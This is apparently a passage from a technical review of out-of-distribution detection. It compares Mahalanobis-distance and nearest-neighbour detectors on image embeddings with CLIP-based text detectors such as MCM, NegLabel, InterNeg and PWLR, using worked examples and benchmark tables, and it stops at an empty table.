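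A fitted distribution also gains more from extra data than a k-NN density estimate does. Quadrupling the number of examples halves the typical error in an estimated mean, regardless of the embedding dimension, but in 512 dimensions it barely reduces the error bound for the k-NN estimate at any realistic sample size. However, fitting a distribution requires an assumption about its shape, usually that each class is Gaussian, and extra data will not correct that assumption if it is wrong.

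### The Mahalanobis score

The Mahalanobis distance gets its scaling for each direction from the covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of every coordinate and the covariance of every pair. The distance from an embedding *z* to a mean μ is

$$
d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)} .
$$

Suppose the data have a mean of (0, 0) and a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, with no correlation. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2/2 = 1 and 2/0.5 = 4. If the data are Gaussian, the density at the first point is about 1,800 times the density at the second.

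With plenty of examples in two dimensions, a k-NN detector would also distinguish these points, because many stored examples would lie near (2, 0) and almost none near (0, 2). With hundreds of dimensions, the examples are sparse, and the directions in which they vary most dominate the Euclidean distances between them. A deviation in a direction in which they vary little then barely changes the k-NN distance.

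Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this distance into a detector for neural networks. They give each class *c* its own mean and let all classes share one covariance matrix:

$$
\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad
\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^{\top} .
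$$

Here *y*ᵢ is the label of the i-th example, *N*c is the number of examples in class *c*, and *N* is the total. The score of a new input is its squared distance to the closest class:

$$
S(z) = \min_c \mathrm{MD}_c(z), \qquad \mathrm{MD}_c(z) = (z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c) .
$$

Leaving out the square root does not change the ranking of inputs. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains that classes share a covariance matrix because most have too few examples to estimate a separate one. A covariance matrix for 512 coordinates has 131,328 free entries, about a hundred times the number of images in an ImageNet class.

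Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model through a link with ordinary classifiers. If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance matrix, Bayes' rule gives the log-probability of class *c* as

$$
\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \pi_c ,
$$

plus terms that are the same for every class (π*c* is the share of examples in class *c*). This expression is linear in *z*, just like the score that a network's last layer computes for each class. The features of a trained network might therefore follow such Gaussians. But the argument only runs one way, since many other distributions also lead to a linear classifier.

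One of the terms that cancel is *z*ᵀΣ⁻¹*z*, which grows as *z* moves away from the centre of the space. The Mahalanobis score keeps this term, but class probabilities do not depend on it, so they can be high even for an input that is far from every class.

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, assigning each image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was as accurate as the network's own classification. Using that smallest distance alone as the OOD score worked less well. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, its FPR95 was 45.49%, against 13.45% for ODIN. Two additions reduced it to 3.58%: a small change to each image that makes it look more ID-like, and a weighted sum of the scores from several layers. Unlike the plain score, both additions have settings that need tuning.

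### Subtracting what the classes share

The plain score detects near-OOD inputs poorly because it adds up deviations in every direction, including those unrelated to class. For a Gaussian class with 512 coordinates, the squared distance of a member from the mean averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. If an input is typical of the class except that it lies four standard deviations from the mean in one direction that is informative about class, its squared distance rises by only about 16, half the standard deviation of that distance among members.

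Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, fit one more Gaussian to all the training data without regard to class. With its mean μ₀ and covariance matrix Σ₀, they compute a second distance MD₀ and subtract it:

$$
S_{\text{rel}}(z) = \min_c\bigl(\mathrm{MD}_c(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z)\bigr) .
$$

This relative Mahalanobis score is equivalent to a likelihood ratio. Each squared distance is −2 times the logarithm of a Gaussian density, up to a constant, so the difference compares how probable the input is under one class with how probable it is under the data as a whole.

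The overall variance in any direction is the variance within classes plus the variance of the class means. The two Gaussians match in directions where the class means coincide, so the subtraction removes the deviation there, but most of it remains in directions where the means are far apart, because the overall Gaussian is so wide that MD₀ is small.

Suppose two equally common classes have means at (−6, 0) and (6, 0) and a variance of 1 in both directions. A single Gaussian fitted to both classes then has a variance of 37 horizontally and 1 vertically. The horizontal direction separates the classes, and the vertical one might represent a property unrelated to class, such as brightness.

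| Input | MD to the nearer class | MD₀ | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 0.43 | 3.57 |
| (6, 2) | 4 | 4.97 | −0.97 |
| (6, 20) | 400 | 400.97 | −0.97 |

The plain score does not distinguish between the first two inputs. The relative score picks out the first, which deviates in the direction that matters for class. Because of the subtraction, however, the third input has the same relative score as an input exactly at a class mean, even though it lies 20 standard deviations from anything in the training data.

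Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. They split the squared distance into contributions from each direction of the covariance matrix. OOD images were clearly further away than ID images in the 120 directions with the largest variance, but about equally far in all the others, which still made up much of the total. Subtracting the background in each direction reduced the contribution of those other directions almost to zero and raised AUROC from 74.98% to 81.08%.

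The improvement was larger for CLIP without further training. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, AUROC rose from 71.40% to 81.83%, and with the datasets reversed it rose from 83.57% to 91.19%. CLIP's encoder has to represent everything that captions mention, so many directions in its embedding space are probably irrelevant to any particular list of classes.

Fine-tuning removed most of the relative score's benefit. After Ren and colleagues trained another large image encoder (a vision transformer, or ViT) to classify CIFAR-100, the plain score reached 94.42% and the relative score 93.09%. They conjecture that fine-tuning discards most of the uninformative directions, which leaves little to subtract.

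They also replaced the Gaussians with a normalising flow, a neural network that can learn more complicated densities. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the flow did slightly better than the Gaussians without subtraction (76.10% vs 74.91%) but worse with it (78.34% vs 81.01%), so a more flexible model does not always detect better.

### The objection that embeddings are not Gaussian

Sun and colleagues rejected normality for their embeddings with the Henze–Zirkler test, which checks all coordinates jointly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* applied the same test to the logits of a Bayesian network trained on handwritten digits. The network's weights vary at random, so its logits for a single image vary too. With 500 samples of the logits for each image, the test rejected normality for all ten digits. Part of the spread in these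 samples comes from the weights, so the result is weaker evidence about how the images of a class are distributed.

Neither result shows how the data depart from a Gaussian or whether the departure harms detection. Müller and Hein (2025) studied both questions in *Mahalanobis++*. They wanted to explain why networks with similar accuracy gave very different results with the Mahalanobis score. For example, SwinV2-B was 87.1% accurate on ImageNet but had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, while a ViT trained with the augreg recipe was 84.5% accurate and had an FPR95 of only 31.3%.

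They propose that the length of the feature vectors explains this. In high dimensions, vectors drawn from one Gaussian all have nearly the same length. SwinV2-B's features have 1,024 coordinates, and vectors drawn from a standard Gaussian with that many coordinates have an average length of about 32, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The lengths of SwinV2-B's features varied far more than expected under its fitted Gaussians, both within classes and between them, while those of the augreg network were roughly as expected.

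Uneven lengths also undermine the shared covariance matrix. Suppose that the features of class A have a length of about 10 and a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, while those of class B have a length of about 40 and a standard deviation of 4. If the classes are equally common, the shared standard deviation is 2.9. An OOD image 3 units from A's mean is three of A's standard deviations away, but only one shared standard deviation. A fairly ordinary image of B, 8 units from B's mean, is 2.7 shared standard deviations away, so it is rated more anomalous than the OOD image. Dividing every vector by its length gives both classes a standard deviation of about 0.1, which puts the OOD image three standard deviations away and the ordinary image two.

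Müller and Hein tested the effect of feature length by rescaling the NINCO features and leaving the ImageNet features unchanged. Doubling the OOD features made SwinV2-B's detector flag every OOD image, and halving them made it accept every one. The detector also accepted a vector of zeros, which should lie far from every class if the classes were the tight clusters that the model assumes.

This explains some failures on synthetic images, such as plain black ones. They cause little activity in the network, so their features are short and the detector accepts them. But Müller and Hein found that photographs of unfamiliar objects, from the NINCO dataset, often had longer features than ImageNet images, which does not fit the explanation that k-NN needs normalisation because OOD embeddings are shorter.

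### Normalising to unit length

The remedy in *Mahalanobis++* is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the score. k-NN detectors already do this, as did SSD+, the Gaussian method that k-NN beat in Sun and colleagues' experiments. The new part is applying this normalisation to the Mahalanobis score for networks trained without it.

After normalisation, SwinV2-B's features were closer to Gaussian in every direction that Müller and Hein plotted, with much lighter tails. The classes' variances also became more alike. The mean squared relative difference between a class's variance and the shared one fell from 0.26 to 0.12, so a typical difference fell from about a half to about a third. The mean squared difference fell from 0.17 to 0.08 for a classifier built on CLIP and stayed at 0.05 for the augreg network.

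Normalisation only partly repairs the Gaussian fit. Vectors of equal length lie on a sphere, whereas samples from a true Gaussian vary in length, and a one-third difference in variance is sizeable. A formal test would probably still reject normality. The evidence does support the claim that uneven lengths were the departure from normality that caused most of the harm. The augreg network strengthens the case, because its lengths were already even and normalisation did not help it. A second network, fine-tuned from the same augreg checkpoint with different settings, had uneven lengths and did benefit, so the quality of the Gaussian fit depends on training details that a user may not know.

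*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix instead. With a small network on four near-OOD comparisons from OpenOOD, the adjustment lowered the Mahalanobis score's average FPR95 from 73.30% to 62.48%. It also improved the relative Mahalanobis score.

### Results on 44 networks

Müller and Hein tested their method on 44 publicly available ImageNet classifiers of various designs and sizes, with accuracies from 75.5% to 90.1%. They used features from the penultimate layer and evaluated on the five OpenOOD datasets for ImageNet, two of which (SSB-hard and NINCO) count as near-OOD. The table gives the average FPR95 over all 44 networks, as a percentage.

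| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | All five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 69.5 | 35.1 | 48.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 62.5 | 29.1 | 42.5 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 52.9 | 23.0 | 34.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 58.8 | 30.5 | 41.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 53.3 | 29.3 | 38.9 |

Normalisation improved the plain score for 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions were augreg networks. The normalised plain score was the best of all 16 scores for 30 networks, and it beat k-NN on every network when averaged over the five datasets.

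The relative score behaves much as the two-class example suggests. Without normalisation, it helps on near-OOD inputs and does slightly worse on far-OOD ones. After normalisation, it has no advantage on near-OOD inputs and is more than six points worse on far-OOD ones. There is therefore little reason to use it on normalised features from classifiers like these.

k-NN came tenth of the 16 scores overall and eighth on far-OOD inputs. On near-OOD inputs it came second to last, behind even the simple method of using the classifier's highest class probability (65.6%). It did beat the unnormalised Mahalanobis score on nine networks, so a comparison that uses only one or two networks could easily favour either method.

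Four of the networks use image encoders from CLIP or its relative SigLIP. This table shows their average FPR95 over the five datasets. NNGuide combines nearest neighbours with the classifier's confidence.

| Image encoder | k-NN | NNGuide | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 35.6 | 31.6 | 43.2 | 28.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 29.9 | 22.3 | 28.2 | 22.4 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 31.2 | 23.4 | 27.1 | 22.0 |
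| SigLIP | 28.7 | 26.1 | 28.8 | 24.5 |

k-NN ranked between sixth and thirteenth on these four networks. Most of its deficit came from near-OOD inputs, where it trailed the normalised Mahalanobis score by 10 to 15 points. On far-OOD inputs the difference was at most 5.5 points, and for SigLIP it was only 0.3. Without normalisation, the Mahalanobis score was worse than k-NN on the smallest CLIP encoder. It also failed badly on noise and other synthetic images with a CLIP-based classifier, accepting at least 10% of them in 14 of 17 tests. The normalised version passed all 17.

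These figures do not show which method suits CLIP's shared space, because all four networks are ImageNet classifiers and the scores use their penultimate features, not the embeddings that CLIP compares with text. CLIP's embeddings already have length 1, so a user who fits Gaussians to them gets the benefit of normalisation.

Training for classification may also put k-NN at a disadvantage, since it did much better with contrastive features in Sun and colleagues' experiments. The 44 networks include one ResNet trained with a supervised contrastive loss, and on that network k-NN came within 2.5 points of the normalised Mahalanobis score (47.0% against 44.5%), the smallest difference in the comparison. The unnormalised Mahalanobis score accepted 95.5% of OOD images there, which is no better than guessing.

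### Labels and storage

The Mahalanobis score requires a class label for every reference image and k-NN doesn't, so comparing the two partly measures the effect of using labels. This may account for some of the difference on near-OOD inputs, since labels indicate which variation lies within a class and which separates classes.

*Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that works without labels. It groups the reference embeddings with k-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of clusters, and uses the cluster centres as class means. Adaloglou and colleagues set the number of clusters to the true number of classes, which a user with unlabelled images may not know. If the user has a list of class names, CLIP can instead be used to give each image the label whose text embedding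 is closest. Adaloglou and colleagues train a classifier on these labels. The labels could also supply class means, though their mistakes would carry over into the fit.

The fitted model is much smaller than the raw reference set. The embeddings of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images take up about 2.6 GB, at 512 numbers per image and 4 bytes per number. A thousand class means take up 2 MB and the covariance matrix 1 MB, so the whole model needs about 3 MB. The relative score adds a second matrix and one more mean, which take up about 1 MB more.

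Computation differs by a similar factor. An exact k-NN search uses all 655 million stored numbers for each new input. A Mahalanobis detector can rescale the space with the covariance matrix once and then measure ordinary Euclidean distances to the thousand means, which takes fewer than a million multiplications per input.

In practice the difference is often smaller. Sun and colleagues note that approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of images, and their detector's FPR95 worsened by less than a point when it kept only 1% of ImageNet. That subset would take up 26 MB at 512 numbers per image. Storage matters most on small devices, or where privacy rules forbid keeping a vector for each person's photograph.

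Updating is easy with either method. A k-NN detector stores the new embeddings. For a new class, Lee and colleagues compute the mean and covariance matrix, then average that matrix into the shared covariance matrix, without retraining the network. Removing a bad example is simpler with k-NN, because removing it from a fitted model requires subtracting its contribution from the mean and the covariance matrix.

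### When each approach should work better

Fitting a distribution should work better than nearest-neighbour distances when the user has labels, each class forms a single compact cloud, and the reference set contains many more images than the embeddings have dimensions. The advantage should be largest for near-OOD inputs that differ from the known classes in directions where those classes vary little. ImageNet classifiers mostly meet these conditions once their features are scaled to unit length. A designer can check for problems using only ID data, by measuring how much the feature lengths vary and whether the classes have similar variances.

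k-NN should work better when a class consists of separate clusters. Suppose that a hospital's "normal scan" class contains images from two scanners, and that along one direction their embeddings form equal clusters centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The class mean is 0, where there are hardly any scans. An OOD image at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero along that direction, so it looks more typical than any real scan, while a k-NN detector would find that its nearest neighbours are unusually far away. Treating the scanners as two classes would solve the problem, but only if somebody knew about it.

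k-NN is also the safer choice when reference images are scarce. With 16 images for each of ten classes and 512 coordinates, the shared covariance matrix describes variation in at most 150 directions. It therefore has no inverse, and the Mahalanobis score is undefined unless the designer reduces the number of coordinates or adds an artificial variance to every direction. A k-NN detector can use the 160 images as they are.

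## The case for comparing images with words

When a user has class names but no reference images, CLIP embeddings of the names can serve as the reference set. Words may be worth using even when images are available, because CLIP's training directly shapes the distances between images and text but not the distances between images. A text reference set is also small, with one embedding per class, and a user can add a class by writing one phrase.

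Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan used CLIP in this way in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). They gave it the names of the known classes and candidate names for the unknown ones, turned the similarities into probabilities, and added up the candidates' probabilities to get the OOD score. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022), Ming, Cai and colleagues object that users rarely have a list of the unknown classes that might appear. A later method, ZOC, uses an extra text decoder to generate candidate names from each image, but some of these may match known classes.

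### Maximum Concept Matching

Ming and colleagues' own detector, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), needs only the names of the known classes. It puts each name into a phrase such as "this is a photo of a dog" and embeds the phrase. Write *u* for the image embedding, *v*₁, …, *v*_K for the text embeddings of the K classes, and τ for the temperature. The score is

$$
S_{\text{MCM}}(u) = \max_i \frac{\exp(u\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(u\cdot v_j/\tau)} .
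$$

The fraction is a softmax, which turns the similarities into positive shares that add up to 1. The largest share is the image's score, and the detector flags the image as out-of-distribution when this score falls below the threshold.

Ming and colleagues set τ to 1, although CLIP's temperature is 0.01 at the end of training. Suppose the known classes are teapot, husky and malamute, and the detector receives images of a teapot, a bicycle and a husky.

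| Image | Cosine with "teapot" | "husky" | "malamute" | Score at τ = 1 | Score at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot (ID) | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.352 | 0.9995 |
| Bicycle (OOD) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.336 | 0.58 |
| Husky (ID) | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.343 | 0.50 |

The scores are much further apart at 0.01, but AUROC and FPR95 depend only on their order. That order is wrong at 0.01, where the husky scores lower than the bicycle because two similar breeds split its share. At 1, both ID images score higher than the bicycle.

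Taking the logarithm shows why. When τ is 1, the cosines differ so little that

$$
\log S_{\text{MCM}}(u) \approx s_{\max} - \bar{s} - \log K ,
$$

where *s*_max is the image's highest cosine and *s̄* its average cosine over all class names. MCM therefore ranks images by how far the best match stands above the average match. The difference is 0.057 for the teapot, 0.030 for the husky and only 0.007 for the bicycle. At a low temperature, the few most similar names dominate the sum, so the score mostly measures how clearly the best class beats the runner-up. That is useful for judging a classification, but an image can be hard to classify and still belong to a known class.

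Subtracting the average also removes anything that raises or lowers all of an image's similarities equally, including much of the modality gap. The plain highest cosine lacks this correction. On ImageNet, with the four usual OOD datasets (iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures), its FPR95 averaged 69.08%, and a softmax at a temperature of 1 reduced this to 42.74%. The correction is not always needed, because with 37 breeds of cats and dogs as the known classes, FPR95 was 0.14% without the softmax and 1.70% with it.

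Ming and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the softmax accepts no more OOD images than the plain highest cosine does. They assume that an OOD image is about equally similar to every class name except its best match, so that its second-highest cosine *s*₂ exceeds the average of these similarities by less than some δ. The result then holds for every temperature above

$$
T = \frac{\lambda (K-1)(\lambda' + \delta - s_2)}{K\lambda - 1} ,
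$$

where λ is the threshold with the softmax and λ′ the threshold without it. For a test with 100 classes they estimate λ = 0.011, λ′ = 0.26, δ = 0.03 and *s*₂ = 0.23, which gives T = 0.65 and so covers their choice of 1. This check is fragile because the denominator is only 0.1. A λ of 0.0106, which also rounds to 0.011, would give T = 1.05. The measured improvement is better evidence for the softmax than the theorem is.

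MCM's average FPR95 rose with the number of classes, from 0.33% with ten ImageNet classes to 32.58% with a hundred and 42.74% with all thousand. A longer list gives an OOD image more names it might resemble. Training still helps where it is possible. When Ming and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the same CLIP model's image features and scored images with Energy, which combines the scores of all classes, FPR95 fell to 35.92%.

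### Adding texts for OOD images to match

MCM can detect only that an image fits the known names poorly. With negative texts, an OOD image can reveal itself by fitting something else better. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, introduced NegLabel, which adds thousands of words from the lexical database WordNet. If *w*₁, …, *w*_M are the embeddings of the negative texts, the score is

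$$
S_{\text{Neg}}(u) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(u\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(u\cdot v_i/\tau)+\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp(u\cdot w_j/\tau)} .
$$

Suppose that the bicycle has a cosine of 0.30 with a single negative text. At a temperature of 0.01 its score is

$$
\frac{e^{21}+2e^{20}}{e^{21}+2e^{20}+e^{30}} \approx 0.0002 .
$$

If the teapot and the husky each have a cosine of 0.15 with the same text, both score above 0.9999. The low temperature no longer penalises the husky, because the numerator adds up all the known classes, however the total is divided among them. Jiang and colleagues give this as a reason for the sum, along with better performance when the images change in style. A low temperature is also necessary here, because at a temperature of 1 the bicycle would score 0.73 and the teapot 0.76, and with thousands of negative texts a single good match would barely affect the total.

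To choose the texts, NegLabel starts with the nouns and adjectives in WordNet. It computes each candidate's cosine similarity with every class name, takes the 95th percentile of these similarities as the candidate's score, and keeps the 10,000 candidates with the lowest scores. Using the 95th percentile instead of the maximum stops one odd class name from ruling out useful words. With ImageNet's thousand classes, however, the roughly 50 closest names don't affect the score, so a near-synonym of a known class can pass if it is far from most of the others.

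NegLabel also splits the negative texts into 100 groups, computes a score with each group and averages the results. Suppose an ID image has a cosine of 0.28 with its best class but, by chance, 0.30 with one negative text. If the score uses all the negative texts at once, it is at most 0.12. With groups, only one of the hundred scores drops, and the average can stay near 0.99. Grouping also reduces the effect of a correct match between an OOD image and a negative text, so it works only if OOD images match many negative texts.

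The theoretical argument for using many negative texts treats each text as a separate test. Suppose an ID image matches each negative text with probability 0.01 and an OOD image with probability 0.02. With 1,000 texts, the expected numbers of matches are 10 and 20, with standard deviations of about 3 and 4. With 10,000 texts, they are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of about 10 and 14, so the two groups overlap much less. This calculation assumes the texts are independent and equally informative. In practice, average FPR95 on ImageNet was 36.14% with 1,000 texts and 25.40% with 10,000, then rose to 31.67% with 50,000. Jiang and colleagues attribute this rise to extra words eventually overlapping with earlier ones or lying closer to the known classes.

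Careful selection accounts for only part of the improvement over MCM, whose FPR95 was 43.93% in the same comparison. Adding 10,000 randomly chosen words, without grouping, lowered the rate to 34.82%. Choosing distant words instead reduced it to 28.19%, and grouping them reduced it further to 25.40%. The extra texts require little time or memory at run time. Jiang and colleagues report about a millisecond per image, and 10,000 embeddings of 512 numbers take up about 20 MB.

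### The objection to choosing words by their distance from other words

NegLabel scores images by image-to-text distance but selects its negative texts by text-to-text distance, which CLIP's loss does not train directly. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this inconsistency causes errors. A word can be far from every class name and still close to photographs of a known class. In one example, an ImageNet image of a triceratops matched "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than it matched "triceratops". In other cases, no single negative text matches the image better than the right class name does, but many weak matches together outweigh it.

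Their detector, InterNeg, selects texts by comparing them with images. It takes 16 known images per class and averages their embeddings to get a mean *p*ᵢ for class *i*. The distance between this mean and the class name is the base distance:

$$
d_i^{\text{base}} = 1-\cos(v_i,p_i) .
$$

A candidate text *w* qualifies only if it is further from every class's images than that class's own name is, that is, if 1 − cos(*w*, *p*ᵢ) > *d*ᵢ^base for all *i*. InterNeg then keeps the 2,000 qualifying texts with the largest total margin:

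$$
D(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl(1-\cos(w,p_i)-d_i^{\text{base}}\bigr) .
$$

Suppose the names of two classes have cosines of 0.30 and 0.28 with their own images. A candidate with cosines of 0.25 and 0.10 qualifies, with a total margin of 0.23. A candidate with cosines of 0.31 and 0.05 fails because it fits the first class's images better than the class name does, even though its average similarity is almost the same.

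The ranking is cruder than the filter. The base distances add the same amount to every candidate's total, so they do not affect the order. The sum of the cosines equals the dot product of *w* with one vector, the sum of the class means after each is scaled to length 1. InterNeg therefore ranks words higher the worse they fit a typical known image, but these words do not necessarily fit OOD images well.

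The second part of InterNeg creates new negative texts while the detector is in use. When a test image scores below 0.35, InterNeg treats it as probably OOD and converts it into a text embedding. It appends a few random vectors, in place of word embeddings, to the phrase "a photo of" and adjusts them iteratively to bring the text encoder's output as close as possible to the image embedding. Mistretta and colleagues used this technique, called modality inversion, in their study of CLIP. InterNeg adds the resulting embedding to the negative texts if it passes the same test against the base distances, and keeps at most 2,000 such embeddings, again those with the largest margins.

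InterNeg thus needs known images and learns from test images, as detectors with a memory bank do. Xu and colleagues still call it zero-shot because it does not train CLIP. They found that four images per class were enough to beat earlier methods. Their reported temperature of 1.0 is puzzling because, with 1,000 class names and 2,000 negative texts, plain cosines would put every score close to a third, and a cut-off of 0.35 would separate very little. Their software may already multiply the cosines by CLIP's scaling factor of 100, which would make the effective temperature 0.01.

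### Results on ImageNet

Xu and colleagues report the following FPR95 figures, as percentages, with ImageNet as ID data. The near-OOD column averages the results for SSB-hard and NINCO.

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average of the four | Near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 32.20 | 38.80 | 46.20 | 58.50 | 43.93 | 79.02 |
| NegLabel | 1.91 | 20.53 | 35.59 | 43.56 | 25.40 | 69.45 |
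| InterNeg | 0.40 | 6.78 | 27.11 | 21.85 | 14.04 | 65.43 |

InterNeg also had the best AUROC of the three, at 97.43% on the four datasets and 82.20% on near-OOD images, where NegLabel reached 75.18%. InterNeg still accepted nearly two thirds of the near-OOD images. In Müller and Hein's tests, the normalised Mahalanobis score accepted 52.9% of them on average, but those networks were trained on ImageNet's labels.

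The near-OOD figure for MCM is probably too pessimistic. In the same row of results, MCM's far-OOD average over iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O is 68.54%. Given the iNaturalist and Textures figures above, that average could be at most 63.6%, even if MCM accepted every image in OpenImage-O, so the two sets of figures must come from different set-ups.

Xu and colleagues tested each part of InterNeg separately on the four datasets. "Text-to-text" and "image-to-text" refer to the distance the detector uses to select words from WordNet or to filter the embeddings it makes from test images.

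| Selection of words | Filter for added embeddings | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text | None added | 94.21 | 25.40 |
| Image-to-text | None added | 94.56 | 24.12 |
| Text-to-text | Text-to-text | 95.89 | 20.84 |
| Text-to-text | Image-to-text | 97.11 | 14.76 |
| Image-to-text | Image-to-text | 97.43 | 14.04 |

Replacing NegLabel's selection rule lowered FPR95 by 1.28 points. Keeping that rule and adding embeddings from test images lowered it by 10.64 points, out of a total improvement of 11.36. The errors that Xu and colleagues found in NegLabel's word selection therefore had a small effect on this benchmark. The filter results give stronger support to their argument for image-to-text distance, because switching the filter to that distance lowered FPR95 by about six points.

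InterNeg's results on smaller images were mixed. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, it had a higher near-OOD AUROC than AdaNeg, the memory-bank method (85.45% against 84.60%), but a worse FPR95 (62.54% against 59.07%). The same happened with CIFAR-10.

### Comparison with stored images

Xu and colleagues report an average AUROC of 90.97% and an FPR95 of 42.19% for k-NN on the four ImageNet datasets. MCM is almost level with it, at 90.8% and 42.7% in Ming and colleagues' own test. The k-NN figures match those that Jiang and colleagues obtained after fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, so the k-NN detector used an encoder adapted to the known classes, while MCM used CLIP as OpenAI released it. The comparison therefore shows that class names alone can match k-NN with a fine-tuned encoder, but not how well k-NN works on CLIP's original embeddings.

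Jia and Wang (2026), in *PWLR*, provide a fairer test by running all detectors on the same frozen model, SigLIP 2, with a hundred ImageNet classes as ID data. Averaged over the four usual datasets, k-NN had an AUROC of 90.42% and an FPR95 of 23.56%, MCM had 96.24% and 13.81%, and NegLabel had 97.82% and 9.12%. On NINCO, k-NN accepted 49.30% of the OOD images and MCM accepted 29.64%. On Textures, however, k-NN accepted fewer than MCM (16.02% against 19.06%), so images may be the better reference when the difference is in surface appearance.

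Ming and colleagues compared two scores on CLIP's features: MCM, which matches images to words, and the Mahalanobis score, which fits distributions to image features. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 73.14%, against 90.77% for MCM. They took its features from the penultimate layer, where Müller and Hein later found that normalisation can matter a great deal, so uneven feature lengths may explain part of the gap. The Mahalanobis score did better in a test where OOD images shared their backgrounds with known birds, wrongly accepting 2.21% of the OOD images, against 5.87% for MCM.

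### Unknown classes that resemble known ones

NegLabel selects words far from the known classes, which seems a poor strategy when the unknown classes are close to the known ones. Jia and Wang's near-OOD tests support this concern. They split a set of cat and dog breeds into 18 known and 19 unknown, and a set of 200 bird species in half. NegLabel had a lower AUROC than MCM on both sets with all three image-text models they tried.

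Their own method, Pairwise Witness Local Rejection (PWLR), describes how known classes differ from one another instead of guessing what the unknown ones might be. For each class, a language model that accepts images picks five similar-looking classes and writes short phrases that distinguish the class from each of them. To distinguish an African grey parrot from a jacamar, which also has colourful tail feathers, a phrase might describe the shape of the parrot's beak. PWLR tests the phrases on images of known classes and keeps those that match the right class clearly better than the others.

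At test time, PWLR selects the five most plausible classes using their names and the average embeddings of their known images. It cuts the new image into nine overlapping or adjacent views, compares them with the phrases, and averages the two best matches for each phrase. A class's local score compares its support with that of its strongest active rival. An image counts as ID only if the weighted combination of local score and overall match is high enough for at least one class.

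PWLR can be added to other detectors. The table gives FPR95 as a percentage.

| Model and test | MCM | MCM with PWLR | NegLabel | NegLabel with PWLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, pets | 38.01 | 27.77 | 27.19 | 24.96 |
| SigLIP 2, birds | 63.72 | 60.07 | 63.30 | 61.97 |
| DFN2B, pets | 33.62 | 33.60 | 43.64 | 38.61 |
| DFN2B, birds | 43.87 | 43.83 | 48.67 | 46.90 |
| PE-Core, pets | 17.47 | 15.92 | 17.16 | 14.18 |
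| PE-Core, birds | 45.70 | 44.39 | 48.70 | 40.52 |

PWLR improved every result here, though its effect on MCM with DFN2B was negligible. The choice of model often mattered more. Replacing SigLIP 2 with PE-Core reduced MCM's FPR95 on pets by more than 20 points. When Jia and Wang regenerated the phrases for the birds, NegLabel with PWLR averaged 61.00% on SigLIP 2, with a standard deviation of 1.56 points. Its advantage over plain NegLabel there is not much larger than the variation between runs.

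It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the contrasts between rivals. Every text that PWLR embeds contains the class name as well as the distinguishing phrase, so an uninformative phrase could pass the screening because the name matches. Only 3% of the phrases failed. On NINCO, NegLabel's FPR95 was 20.98% and PWLR's was 16.97%. When the rivals were shuffled, PWLR's was 19.15%, so nearly half of the improvement remained without the intended pairings. PWLR also takes about 164 milliseconds per image on a small graphics processor, compared with 37 for NegLabel.

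### Dependence on class names and word lists

Class names limit how well a text-based detector can work. ImageNet has separate classes for the bird and the machine called a crane, but the phrase "a photo of a crane" gives both the same embedding. A more specific name solves this, but CLIP may have no useful embedding for a factory's part number or a newly described defect. In such cases, a few reference images are likely to represent the class better than any name.

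The phrase around the class name also affects detection. Ming and colleagues embedded each class name in five phrases, including "a blurry photo of a" and "a photo of many", and averaged the embeddings. With a larger CLIP model, this lowered MCM's FPR95 on ImageNet from 38.17% to 35.23%, slightly better than the result with an existing set of 80 phrases.

In detectors that use negative texts, the source of the words can matter more than the rule for selecting them. Xu and colleagues replaced WordNet with two other word lists and measured average FPR95 on the four ImageNet datasets.

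| Word list | NegLabel | InterNeg |
|---|---|---|
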